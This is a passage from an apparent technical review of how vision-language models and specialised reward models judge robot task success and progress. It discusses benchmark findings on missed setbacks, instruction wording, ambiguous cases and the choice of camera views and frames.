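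Annotators split each task into units, such as each book that has to go on a shelf, and marked when the robot completed a unit, failed at it or undid it. A program turned these marks into a reference score that tracks progress over time. The robot loses credit for a placement that has to last if the object falls off, but it keeps credit for an action that only has to happen once. Liang and colleagues compared 27 judges with this reference, including 19 specialised judges and seven general-purpose VLMs.

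Random robot videos contain few cases where a judge's usual cues are misleading, so the benchmark collects such cases into groups. Three of the groups concern what the robot did:

- *Motion without effect.* A robot goes through the motions of watering a plant, but the plant gets no water and the can later tips over. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine judges on this attempt. Six of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, held or raised their score after the failed watering.
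- *A wrong object or destination.* A robot picks up a product, carries it and lets it go over the wrong basket. Opus 5.5 rose to full progress. Several specialised judges dipped at the release and then recovered, and only one, VLAC-Cut, ended near zero.
- *An achieved state later lost.* A robot putting books back on a shelf sweeps the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds, and the reference score drops to zero. Five of nine judges dropped to 0.05 or below. VLAC-Cut, which had been right about the basket, ended higher than before.

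Liang and colleagues chose these single attempts as illustrations, but a larger count supports the first. On 922 one-second steps, the robot had completed an action that the task called for, but the task was no closer to done. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5.5 were giving some credit for the action itself, since they were 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to report progress on these steps than on steps where neither the actions nor the task had advanced.

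Elapsed time is another misleading cue. In most successful videos, later frames show more progress, so a score that simply rises with time looks accurate. Liang and colleagues examined 131 attempts that went backwards at some point or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 judges, scores correlated better with time than with the state of the task on most of these attempts. The two correlations were usually close, so this is a tendency, and it varies between judges. Robometer's scores correlated better with time on 75% of the attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol's did on 39%.

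### Good at picking the best attempt, poor at noticing setbacks

The benchmark's main result is a split between two abilities. In 28 tasks, some attempts got further than others, and Liang and colleagues checked how often the judge gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 85% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 82%, and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised judge with 27 billion parameters, 75%. Picking at random would give 44%.

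Final scores also work well as a filter. All of the attempts in Robometer's top-scoring 10% were fully complete, compared with 93% in RoboReward's, 87% in Sol's and 47% in a random selection.

The judge did much worse at tracking setbacks. The test covers the 17,381 one-second steps on which the reference score changed, and checks whether the judge's score moved in the same direction. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the reference score fell on only 1,702 of these steps. A program that always answered "rising" would be right 90% of the time without detecting any setbacks.

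Liang and colleagues use the F1 score for falls instead. It combines recall, the share of real falls that the judge reports, with precision, the share of reported falls that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A perfect judge scores 1, and a program that always answers "rising" scores 0. A program that always answers "falling" would catch every fall, but only 9.8% of its reports would be right, which gives an F1 of about 0.18.

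| Judge | Recall for falls | Precision for falls | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 24% | 74% | 0.366 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames at a time | 36% | 33% | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole sequence | 24% | 70% | 0.354 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two frames at a time | 33% | 26% | 0.294 |
| Robometer 4B | 26% | 18% | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4% | 21% | 0.072 |

Sol has the highest F1 of any single-camera judge, 0.366, but still misses three out of four falls. Robometer does barely better than answering "falling" every time, and RoboReward does worse than that, although it was one of the best filters. RoboReward's five grades are so coarse that its score stayed the same on 73% of the steps. This hardly matters for sorting finished attempts, but it makes the score nearly useless for detecting a setback as it happens.

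General-purpose VLMs and specialised judges fail in different ways. When general-purpose VLMs see the whole sequence, they rarely report a drop in progress, but the stronger ones are usually right when they do. Most specialised judges have noisy scores that dip even when the robot is doing well. The median one reported a drop on a quarter of the steps where the task was advancing, so a robot that stopped at every reported drop would keep interrupting good work.

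The test is somewhat harsh on all the judges. Robometer processes eight frames per video, and Liang and colleagues interpolated between them, which can smooth out a brief drop. About half of the falls also depend on a labelling rule in the reference, which gives a robot provisional credit during an attempt and removes it if the attempt fails. It is also sensible to give credit only once an object is in place, but a judge that does this would keep a flat score through a failed attempt, and the test counts that as an error. Better-matched rules might raise the F1 scores, but the mismatch wouldn't explain the rising scores for the wrong basket and the unwatered plant.

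### Why a drop is noticed and a wrong placement is not

How well the judges detect a fall depends heavily on its cause. Of the 1,702 falls, 704 follow a drop or a failed release, and 54 follow a placement at a wrong destination. Some judges report falls much more often than others, so Liang and colleagues compared each judge's recall for a given cause with how often it reports a fall on any step. The two rates would be equal for a judge that reported falls at random.

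After drops, every general-purpose VLM beat its base rate by 10 to 36 percentage points. After wrong placements, none beat it by more than 4 points. When the VLMs saw whole sequences, they caught between 0% and 6% of the wrong placements. Robometer did better, at 19 points above its base rate, but no specialised judge caught more than half of the wrong placements. The individual percentages are rough because there were few wrong placements, but the gap between drops and wrong placements appears for every VLM tested.

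The likely reason is that a drop looks wrong whatever the instruction is. By comparing two frames, a judge can see that an object has gone from the gripper to the table, which sets back almost any task involving that object. When the robot puts a product in the wrong basket, the grasp, carry and release look the same as in a successful attempt. To notice the mistake, the judge has to work out which basket the instruction means, find it in the image and check that the product went there.

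Final scores were better at separating failures of this kind from successes. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed attempts with missing effects or broken constraints scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 12% for Opus 5.5, but 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialised judge. A judge can have a low percentage without detecting the actual errors. If a robot put one of four objects in the wrong place and never moved the other three, its final score would be low even if the judge missed the misplaced object.

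### Are wrong objects easy to catch?

FailBench seems to contradict RRM-Bench-1K, which finds broken constraints the hardest case for progress scores. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues write that judges mostly catch semantic failures. The conflict arises partly because the papers use different terms. FailBench calls a failure semantic when the robot acts on the wrong object or on one of the wrong colour. It lists releasing an object in the wrong place among the physical failures, which judges mostly miss. The two papers therefore agree that wrong destinations are hard to judge.

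They also differ in what they test: FailBench tests the judge's verdict on a finished attempt, while RRM-Bench-1K tests whether the judge's score falls at the moment of the error. A judge can miss a wrong placement when it happens and still reject the attempt at the end.

FailBench's remark about wrong objects looks too optimistic. It comes from the same informal inspection as the finding that judges lean towards success, and one of FailBench's own sources gives it little support. Half of the 50 failures in that source involve a wrong object, and the other half involve a wrong state or placement. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 on them and Gemma 4 scored 0.71, but GPT-4o scored only 0.57, and the three Qwen models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. The judges saw only the first and last frames from one camera, which may account for some of the errors. The scores also don't separate wrong objects from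 wrong placements.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. This benchmark has 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 on real hardware. To test how well a judge interprets instructions, it has the judge score how much progress the robot made between the start and the end of a successful attempt. The judge scores the same video twice, once with the correct instruction and once with one that names a different object, action, placement or constraint. A judge that interprets instructions well should report more progress with the correct one.

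| Judge | Ranks a success above a failure | Different object | Different action | Different placement | Different constraint | Correct instruction wins all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 61% | 94% | 87% | 91% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88% | 68% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 81% | 95% | 88% | 99% | 70% |
| Robometer 4B | 81% | 54% | 85% | 71% | 72% | 29% |

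The first column covers the usual task of ranking successful attempts above unsuccessful ones, and the next four show how often the correct instruction beat each kind of altered one. All four judges did worst when the altered instruction named a different object. In those comparisons, Sol gave both instructions the same gain 11% of the time and preferred the one naming the wrong object 28% of the time. The last column shows how often the correct instruction won all four comparisons for the same attempt. With random gains, this would happen one time in five, so Robometer's 29% is not far above chance.

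A judge can be very good at ranking successes above failures but weak at checking whether the robot handled the object named in the instruction. The two abilities are hard to separate in most test sets, because the robot usually handles the right object even when it fails.

The placement results look much better in RoboValue than in RRM-Bench-1K, where every VLM missed most of the wrong placements. This may be because the judge in RoboValue compares the start with the end and only has to rank one instruction above another. If an instruction names a place where the object clearly isn't, the last frame shows the mismatch. If it names a different object, the last frame still shows something in the right place, and the judge has to identify whether it is the right object. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that judges often fail to connect the object in the instruction with the one the robot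 is handling.

A laboratory can test for both errors directly by taking successful rollouts from its own robot, swapping the named object or destination in the instruction, and counting how often the judge still passes them. This needs no new recordings. It doesn't replace testing on real failures, because a robot that goes to the wrong basket may hesitate or collide with something, but it shows whether the judge uses the instruction at all.

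### Lost achievements and failed repairs

Judges respond more often when a robot destroys something it had already achieved than when it puts an object in the wrong place. Every general-purpose VLM in RRM-Bench-1K reported these losses more often than its base rate. Robometer detected 55% of them, 40 percentage points above its base rate, while VLAC-Cut detected 15% and RoboReward none. This is the benchmark's weakest comparison, though, because all 66 losses come from only seven attempts, and one event like the toppled shelf can account for many of them.

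RoboValue has more evidence on what happens after an error. Its operators controlled the robots through virtual-reality equipment and recorded matched attempts that begin with the same kind of failure. The robot then either carries on without fixing the error, fixes it, or tries to fix it and fails. The errors are deliberate, unlike those in RRM-Bench-1K, but the matched design separates attempted repairs from successful ones.

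When a repair fails, a good score should fall when the error happens, rise while the robot is correcting it, and fall again once the correction has clearly failed. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell at that last stage in only 48% of cases, and Opus 5.5's in 46%. When the repair succeeded, their scores rose at the same stage in 89% and 81% of cases respectively. Both models are much better at recognising successful repairs than failed ones. This fits the bias towards success that Navasardyan and colleagues describe, although a general tendency to raise the score over time would produce the same pattern.

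The judges usually get at least one stage of the sequence wrong. Sol's score moved in the correct direction at all three stages in 31.5% of failed repairs, and Opus 5.5's in 14.3%. Random guessing would achieve this 12.5% of the time. Sol did no better than LIV, an older model that only compares single images with text and scored 31.6%.

Liu and colleagues found that some scores fall when an error occurs but rise again while the error remains. In one failed repair, the score from Robo-Dopamine 2.0, a specialised judge, fell after the initial error and rose during the attempted correction. It dipped briefly when the correction failed, then rose again with the error still unfixed. A robot that used this score to decide whether to continue would have had only a short warning.

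Progress also depends on what the robot has already done, as when it has to press the same button three times. Liu and colleagues measured how closely scores rose with time in successful attempts with repeated scenes like this, with 100 being a perfect match. Sol scored 90, Opus 5.5 scored 56 and Robometer scored 2. A score that only tracked elapsed time would also do well on this test. TOPReward, which uses the probability a VLM gives to the task being complete, scored 91 with its larger model, but only 25 when Liu and colleagues played ordinary successful videos forwards and then backwards. Sol scored 96 on that second test, so it was following the scene and not just the time.

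Robometer scored a high 89 on the reversed videos, which is unsurprising because its training included videos with reversed sections. But the score it gave the robot fell after only 45% of failed repairs. Reversed videos differ from real setbacks because the robot undoes its own work, with every object returning along the path it came by. In a real setback, a dropped mug falls, rolls and ends up somewhere new, often while the arm continues as if nothing had happened.

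## Wording the task and the standard of success

A judge can link every word of an instruction to the right object and still give a wrong verdict, because an instruction doesn't fully define success. "Put the cup by the plate" leaves open how close the cup has to be, whether it may lie on its side, whether the gripper has to let go, and whether the cup has to stay there. Two careful people could both understand the instruction, watch the same rollout, and disagree about whether the robot succeeded.

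### What "near" leaves open

Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, gave two general-purpose models from 2025 an instruction and a video, and asked only for success or failure. The 1,032 videos show simulated robot arms doing four tasks, and half the videos of each task are successes. The share of videos that each model passed follows from its published precision and recall for successes:

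share passed = 0.5 × recall / precision.

| Task | True success rate | Passed by GPT-4.1 | Passed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in another | 50% | 38% | 42% |
| Put an object on another | 50% | 39% | 64% |
| Pick up an object | 50% | 35% | 69% |
| Move an object near another | 50% | 15% | 65% |

The two models nearly agree on "in" but differ by 50 percentage points on "near". The question didn't specify how small a gap counts as "near", though this may not be the only cause, since Saurabh and colleagues also found that the models had trouble detecting the gap between objects.

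A checkable question settles such points before anyone looks at the results. For the cup, it might be:

> At the end of the recording, is the white cup standing upright on the table beside the dinner plate, with a gap narrower than the cup, and has the gripper let go of it? Answer "failure" if the cup is on the plate, on its side or still in the gripper, if it was in place earlier but no longer is, or if the robot moved a different cup. Ignore which way the handle points.

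The gap is given in cup widths because a camera image has no scale for measuring distance. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists exact distances among the things a judge working from verbal descriptions handles badly.

Whether success should require the robot to let go of the object depends on the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026), a real robot arm puts a lid on a pot. The reference rule counts an attempt as a success when the end of the arm is within 2.5 cm of a target point along each horizontal axis and 3.5 cm vertically. The rule doesn't check whether the arm has released the lid, so a model asked to require an open gripper could reject attempts that the rule counts as successes.

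### Having the judge write the criterion

Writing such a question for each of hundreds of tasks is a lot of work, so D&A (short for "describe and assess") has the model do it. In the first call, the model lists the objects in the scene in as much detail as the instruction requires, such as the title of a particular book. In the second, it describes what the robot did with those objects, without seeing the instruction. In the third, it gets the instruction and the description, writes down what the finished task would look like, and scores each moment against that.

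Memmel and colleagues withhold the instruction from the second call because a model that knows the intended task tends to describe it as happening. They asked GPT-5.3 to score a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt" when the robot was folding it, and the model wrote a program that gave credit for any change between frames. Because their request had described the video as showing unfolding, it is safer to state what the robot was told to do without saying what the video shows.

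Memmel and colleagues tested what the written criterion contributes by removing parts of the method and then ranking the Robometer team's recordings from unfamiliar laboratories. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect order.

| Set-up | No written criterion | Written criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One call for everything | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| Separate description, no object list | 0.343 | 0.457 |
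| Separate description with object list | 0.546 | 0.626 |

The criterion improved results in all three set-ups, by 0.075 to 0.114. (The paper's text gives the gain in the first row as 0.18, which doesn't match its table.) The separate description made results worse unless the model also had the object list, because the description left out objects that mattered to the task.

D&A writes a new criterion for every rollout, after the model has read what the robot did. This is a weakness for evaluation because the standard can shift between two attempts at the same task. Liang and colleagues warn that judges that generate their own list of steps can produce a smooth score for the wrong procedure. A laboratory comparing policies can avoid both problems by having a model draft the criterion once, having a person correct it, and using the same text for every rollout.

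### Grades for partly successful attempts

When the question includes several requirements, a rollout can meet some and miss others. Lee and colleagues gave RoboReward a five-grade rubric for such cases. The rubric covers only the final state, not how long the robot took.

| Grade | Final state, in paraphrase | The cup and the plate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed | The cup is back where it started |
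| 2 | A small change, far from enough | The cup is slightly closer to the plate |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet | The cup is by the plate, tilted and still in the gripper |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet | The cup is upright and released, but the gap is a little too wide |
| 5 | Every requirement is met | The cup meets the whole description |

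Suppose the robot carries the right cup to the plate and lets go, but the cup tips over and stays on its side. Only one requirement is unmet, so the grade is 4 if standing upright is a minor requirement and 3 if it is a major one. The rubric can't determine which it is, because that depends on the cup. Standing upright hardly matters for an empty plastic cup, but for a full cup of coffee it matters more than the distance does. Whoever writes the question has to mark which requirements are major, or the judge will decide case by case.

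Lee and colleagues chose grades over pass-or-fail after training policies on three simulated tasks. Learned grades worked about as well as a learned continuous score and clearly better than a learned pass-or-fail reward. People also find grades easier to apply consistently than a continuous scale.

### Long tasks in separate parts

A grade shows how far the robot got, but not which part went wrong. If the instruction is to set a place at the table with a plate, a cup beside it, and a fork on a folded napkin, a judge can answer a separate question about each item. Liang and colleagues note that scoring a task in stages prevents an early achievement from pushing the overall score to its maximum and makes setbacks within a stage visible. However, the judge has to identify the current stage correctly. One system in their survey, Thea, compares the camera image with an explicit condition for the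 step and returns "in process", success or failure, together with its evidence.

Some subgoals need a second check at the end, since the arm may knock the cup over while reaching for the fork.

Errors also add up when a rollout must pass every subgoal to count as a success. If a judge accepts 95% of the subgoals a robot achieved, and its errors are independent, it will pass only 0.95⁵ = 77% of flawless rollouts with five subgoals. That figure would be higher if the errors shared a cause, such as a badly placed camera. Even so, reporting the success rate for each subgoal and asking about the whole task separately is better than multiplying the subgoal results together.

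### The same task in other words

A well-defined question should get the same score when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this on 2,390 rollouts of real robots with known progress. They collected 21,673 rewordings, about nine per rollout, and verified that the meaning was unchanged. The rewordings are of three kinds, illustrated here with invented examples. Some change individual words ("set the cup beside the plate"), some change the sentence structure ("by the plate is where the cup should go"), and some switch between the action and its goal ("the cup should end up by the plate").

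Jeung and colleagues found that rewording alone could flip a VLM's verdict on identical behaviour between failure and success. This instability was severe across commercial and open VLMs, and it grew as the wording moved further from the original. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. *GridWM-Judge* reports similar brittleness in simple grid worlds, where harmless changes to the wording, the order of the evidence or the way the scene was drawn altered the verdicts.

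Specialised judges were much more stable when the instruction was reworded, although they had done poorly on pass-or-fail verdicts in unfamiliar laboratories. Stability alone is not enough, because a judge that ignored the instruction would also be perfectly stable. This is a real concern, since Robometer often failed to prefer the correct object in RoboValue. A useful test therefore includes both rewordings, which should leave the score unchanged, and swaps of the object or destination, which should lower it.

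Memmel and colleagues built a small benchmark with ten wordings for each of 14 tasks. D&A, running on Gemini 3 Flash, reached a Kendall's τ of 0.67 on it, compared with 0.56 for Robometer and 0.43 for RoboReward. That is a good result for ordering attempts, but it doesn't show how much a single rollout's score changes with the wording. Until someone measures that, a laboratory should fix one wording before comparing policies and rescore a sample of rollouts with a few others. The comparison is inconclusive if the better policy changes with the wording.

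### Using demonstrations to improve the question

Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, searches for a wording that works by rewriting the judge's instruction and leaving the judge itself unchanged. It starts from successful demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten on the real robot, in which someone has marked when the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration off at every time step to produce many clips, most of which show an unfinished task.

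The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, scores the clips with the current instruction. A second VLM then gets a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five examples that it got wrong, and writes a new instruction. Its orders are to define success by what is visible, give a short checklist, include rules for failures and unclear cases, and list what to ignore. It also has to avoid criteria that depend on seeing every moment, because the judge receives only a few frames. The new instruction replaces the old one only if it improves this score:

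score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

The process runs for 100 steps, with ten separate runs per task. The weight of 0.01 makes the score penalize false acceptances heavily. Rejecting one more percentage point of unfinished clips raises the score as much as going from accepting no finished clips to accepting all of them. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00, and a perfect one scores 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues use several runs because a run that reaches the reject-everything solution rarely leaves it.

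| Simulated task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its bin | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% | 87% → 84% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% | 66% → 53% |
| Place a round nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% | 48% → 57% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% | 50% → 71% |

The method removed every false acceptance on these clips, but balanced accuracy (calculated here from the published rates) fell on two of the four tasks. With the improved question, the model rejects 93% of the square-nut clips in which the robot finished the task, which would make the question useless for measuring a success rate. It can still help in training, where false acceptances do the most damage. Across six simulated tasks and the lid on the pot, policies trained with the new instructions generally did better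 than those trained with the original ones. Gumbsch and colleagues report gains in success rate of up to 40% in one simulator and about 20% on the real robot.

The percentages in the table come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so they don't measure how well the instructions work on new recordings. The clips are also all successful attempts cut short, with no failed attempts among them.

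Some of the discovered instructions are strange. One for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a green dot near the spout, probably a marker that the simulator draws. One for closing a box requires the box to be off the table, which isn't part of the task. Another calls a blue stick red. Gumbsch and colleagues argue that such descriptions match how the model perceives the scene, and policies trained with alternative instructions for two tasks performed about equally well. But a criterion that requires a green dot will fail in scenes without one.

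A laboratory that wants to measure success rates could run the same search with a weight of 1 instead of 0.01, which makes the score twice the balanced accuracy. The laboratory should also add real failures to the clips, hold out some recordings for testing, and have a person read the highest-scoring instruction.

### Care and quality

A robot can meet every requirement for the cup and still slam it down or scrape the plate on the way. To test whether models detect this, Saurabh and colleagues asked them to grade successful rollouts as high, medium or low quality and gave them the decision rules that human graders had used. The three grades were equally common in the test set.

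The best result was from GPT-4.1, which gave the exact grade 48% of the time when the task was to put one object on another. Five of the eight combinations of model and task scored below the one third expected from random guessing among the three grades. The models often missed hesitation, vibration, an unstable grasp, a slight collision or a brief loss of control. They gave too much weight to the final state and often graded too generously when the robot dropped or hit something near the end.

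GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind the models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But the problem also occurs in other models. Liang and colleagues cite a real-robot study by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models overrated unsafe behaviour that people rejected.

A rubric that covers only the final state leaves out collisions along the way, so it needs separate questions about how carefully the robot acted. "Did the gripper touch the plate?" and "Did the cup tip at any point?" are easier to check against a recording than "Was the quality high?", though they may still be hard to answer from a few frames. Saurabh and colleagues did not test questions of this kind.

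### When nobody can tell

Even a carefully worded question leaves some rollouts ambiguous. A person who labelled 200 clips from the community recordings that Chen used for RoboJev found 65 of them ambiguous. Benchmarks tend to hide this problem. Lee and colleagues, for example, discarded test examples whose grade a person could not confirm, so RoboReward's error rate mostly reflects cases that people can decide.

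How a laboratory counts the ambiguous clips can matter more than which judge it uses. If 90 of the other 135 clips were successes, the success rate would be 67% without the ambiguous clips, 45% if they all count as failures and 78% if they all count as successes.

Many prompts don't let the judge report that a case is doubtful. Saurabh and colleagues allowed only "Successful" or "Failure", and Gumbsch and colleagues allowed only 1 or 0. One instruction that Demo2Reward found for the box task is to accept doubtful cases if the box appears closed and lifted. The model's confidence is a poor substitute for a third answer. On the "near" task, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its chosen verdict an average probability of 0.9999, although 44% of the videos it passed were failures.

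The question put to the model should offer at least four answers: success, failure, "the recording does not show it" and "the instruction does not settle it". The last two need different remedies. If the arm hides the cup, another camera may help. If the instruction was to put the cup by the plate, the cup is a hand's width away and nobody has defined "by", a person has to decide what the task requires and then rescore the earlier rollouts by the same rule.

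Offering these answers doesn't guarantee that a judge will use them. ProgressLM, a judge trained to estimate progress, can return "unanswerable", but Liang and colleagues found that none of the 27 judges they tested signalled when the decisive view was missing. A laboratory should therefore test its judge on clips that people could not decide, to measure how often it returns "can't tell", and on clear clips, to measure how often it returns that answer when it could have given a verdict.

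## Choosing the frames and camera views

When a judge answers that the recording does not show the result, rewording the prompt won't help, because the images lack the necessary information. A laboratory controls what the judge sees when it mounts the cameras and when it chooses which frames to send. It can choose different frames at any time, but it can't film a finished rollout again from a better angle.

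### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Visual evidence | A task it can settle | A task it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Last frame, one camera | Put the apple in the open bowl | Press the button three times |
| A few frames, one camera | Move the mug from the counter to the sink | Move the cup without touching the plate |
| Whole video, one camera | Press the button three times | Put the bottle opener in the drawer, if the camera faces the drawer's front |
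| Whole video, several cameras | Put the bottle opener in the drawer | Tighten the screw firmly |

The last frame is enough when the task is to leave objects in a lasting arrangement that the camera can see clearly. But it doesn't show how the scene started, so a mug that was already in the sink looks like a success. Adding the first frame solves that problem. Frames from the middle show how the robot got there, but they can miss brief events. Chen's examples are contact with the target, spills and recoveries.

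Widely spaced frames can miss a brief event. Suppose an attempt lasts 45 seconds and the cup touches the plate for two of them. Ten evenly spaced frames are five seconds apart, so the chance that one of them catches the contact is about 2/5, or 40%. With four frames, it is 2/15, or 13%. Catching the contact for certain requires a gap of two seconds or less, which takes at least 24 frames.

More footage doesn't guarantee a better verdict. One FailBench source, UR5-Fail, has only the first and last frames from three cameras, yet Navasardyan and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.84 for Gemini 3 Flash on it. The robot there picks up, places and pushes objects on a table, so success depends mostly on where the objects end up. The same model did much worse on REASSEMBLE's assembly tasks, even with video from three cameras.

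### How much do extra frames help?

On the rollouts from unseen laboratories, Chen found that RoboJev's AUROC was 0.776 from the final frame alone and 0.890 with its full input, which for these rollouts was ten frames from the main camera. RoboJev put 22% of success-failure pairs in the wrong order when given only the final frame, and 11% when given all ten.

Going from four frames to ten seems to matter much less. RoboJev's starting model had an AUROC of 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, though Chen warns that this comparison is not controlled, because the prompt wording also changed. The final-frame comparison at least uses the same trained model, and Chen gives no such warning about it, but the two prompts probably differed there as well. An earlier four-frame version of RoboJev scored 0.872, but it was also trained on different data, so we can learn little about the effect of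 the number of frames by comparing it with the released model.

On the SO-101 arm, the extra images barely changed the starting model's AUROC, which was 0.983 with four frames and 0.979 with ten frames plus final views from two other cameras. A laboratory can run the missing controlled test by changing only the number of frames, with the same rollouts and prompt.

### Cropping to the part that matters

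If the decisive detail fills a tiny part of the picture, sending more frames doesn't make it any larger. Navasardyan and colleagues tried cropping the footage instead. A model called the localiser gets the instruction and four frames from across the attempt, then draws one box around the region that should settle whether the attempt worked. The localiser isn't given the outcome, though it may be able to infer it from the frames. A program then crops the footage from fixed cameras to that box. It leaves footage from wrist cameras and other moving cameras whole, presumably because a fixed box would lose its target as the camera moved. The judge then gets the resulting footage with the same prompt, number of frames and settings as it had without cropping.

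With Gemini 3 Flash as both localiser and judge, cropping raised average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. If both changes were equally likely, a split that uneven would be very rare (p = 0.0015). But results differed greatly between sources.

| Source | Full frame | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, simulated | 0.693 | 0.800 |
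| RoboArena | 0.740 | 0.810 |
| Robometer's unseen laboratories | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| REASSEMBLE, assembly | 0.567 | 0.591 |
| BridgeData attempts with constructed failures | 0.780 | 0.740 |
| Moving items between bins | 0.918 | 0.873 |

Navasardyan and colleagues report that cropping helped most where the workspace was wide and the decisive object was small. SimplerEnv alone accounts for half of the net gain in correct verdicts. Without it, cropping corrected 165 wrong verdicts and made 134 correct ones wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The evidence for cropping real footage is therefore weaker than the overall gain suggests.

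The losses may come from missing context. If an item is still in the first bin, the robot never moved it, but a crop around the second bin leaves that item out. In the BridgeData attempts, it is easier to notice that the robot handled the wrong object when the right one is also in the picture. This is only a guess, since cropping turned just nine correct verdicts into wrong ones in each of those two sources.

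Navasardyan and colleagues also tested other ways of using the box, with Gemini as the localiser and Gemma 4 as the judge. Gemma scored 0.768 on full frames and 0.787 on crops. Blacking out everything outside the box but keeping the frame at full size gave 0.784, and enlarging the crop to the size of the original frame gave 0.774. The benefit seems to come from removing distractions, since masking adds no detail and works almost as well as cropping. Enlarging a crop can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, so a small part needs a closer camera.

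The effect of cropping depends on the judge as well as the box. On SimplerEnv, Gemini's boxes raised Gemini's own score by 10.7 percentage points and left Gemma's unchanged. When Gemma drew its own boxes, its average was 0.775, so most of the gain disappeared. Cropping also changed about 18% of all Gemini's verdicts in one direction or the other, so a laboratory that starts cropping halfway through a comparison of policies may mistake that change for a difference between the policies.

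### Three views of the same grapes

Adding cameras helps only if the judge combines their views. In one UR5-Fail attempt, a robot has to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closes. The grapes appear to be between the jaws from the first camera, but the second and third cameras show them still on the table. The judge received all three views and answered "success", and wrote in its reasoning that the grapes were "now inside the gripper jaws".

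A single camera flattens depth, so an object behind the gripper can look as if the gripper is holding it. In one example from the informal inspection by Navasardyan and colleagues, the other two views showed that the gripper wasn't holding the object, but the judge didn't use them to correct the first. Because the inspection was informal, it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, studied a related illusion in rendered rooms. They moved the camera towards one of two similar objects until the picture gave the wrong impression of their relative sizes. With that view alone, a model gave the physically correct answer 25% of the time. Adding a depth map, which records the distance to every point in the image, raised this to 33%, but also raised the share of answers that followed the misleading picture from 57% to 65%. A second viewpoint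 raised correct answers to 51%. The questions were about objects in rooms, not robots, but the results suggest buying a second camera before a depth sensor.

### Hiding the decisive camera

RRM-Bench-1K provides a direct test on robots because it includes recordings of many attempts from several cameras. Liang and colleagues marked 715 videos as sufficient to judge the task, 374 as showing only part of what mattered, and 28 as insufficient. They then compared sufficient and less complete views of the same attempt, so that only the camera changed.

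They scored the judges with macro-F1, the mean of the F1 for rises in progress and the F1 for falls. Scores were lower on the reduced views for 24 of the 26 judges they could test this way. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped from 0.559 to 0.491, Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.618 to 0.557, and Robometer from 0.582 to 0.527.

The choice of camera can change the final score. In one successful attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. The front camera showed every step, but the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and missed the placement. Opus 5.5's final score was 1.00 from the front view but only 0.04 from the wrist view, which would wrongly indicate that the robot had failed.

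None of the judges could signal that a view didn't show the task, and for the general-purpose VLMs this was partly because of the prompts. When Liang and colleagues showed the VLMs two frames at a time, they required an answer of +1 or −1. On 22 views that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven VLMs then reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps. When the VLMs scored the whole sequence instead, their scores hardly changed, which is sensible when the task isn't visible. The prompts gave these models no way to abstain, so the experiment doesn't show that they are unable to.

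### What extra cameras add

Some specialised judges have separate inputs for different cameras, and these did better with more views. On attempts filmed with three cameras, four versions of Robo-Dopamine gained between 0.072 and 0.101 macro-F1 over a single view, and SOLE-R1, which takes one outside view and one wrist view, gained 0.048. All five scored higher with a poor main view plus the other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. The Robo-Dopamine gains are somewhat overstated, because in the single-camera test Liang and colleagues had to put the same image in all three inputs.

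Flora-Rewarder takes several camera views tiled into one picture, and this did not improve its results. The reason could be that tiling gives each view fewer pixels if the picture stays the same size, but the study didn't isolate the cause.

For general-purpose VLMs, whether joint input from several cameras beat a vote across them depended on the task. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two moments at a time, seeing three views together raised its macro-F1 from 0.635 to 0.727, which was 0.048 higher than a majority vote of its separate answers for each camera. When it scored whole sequences, three views still helped, but the vote did better than the joint input, as it did for all four VLMs in this comparison. A vote might have corrected the grapes verdict, since two of the three cameras showed what had happened. Voting would work poorly for the drawer if two cameras faced its front and only one could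 see inside.

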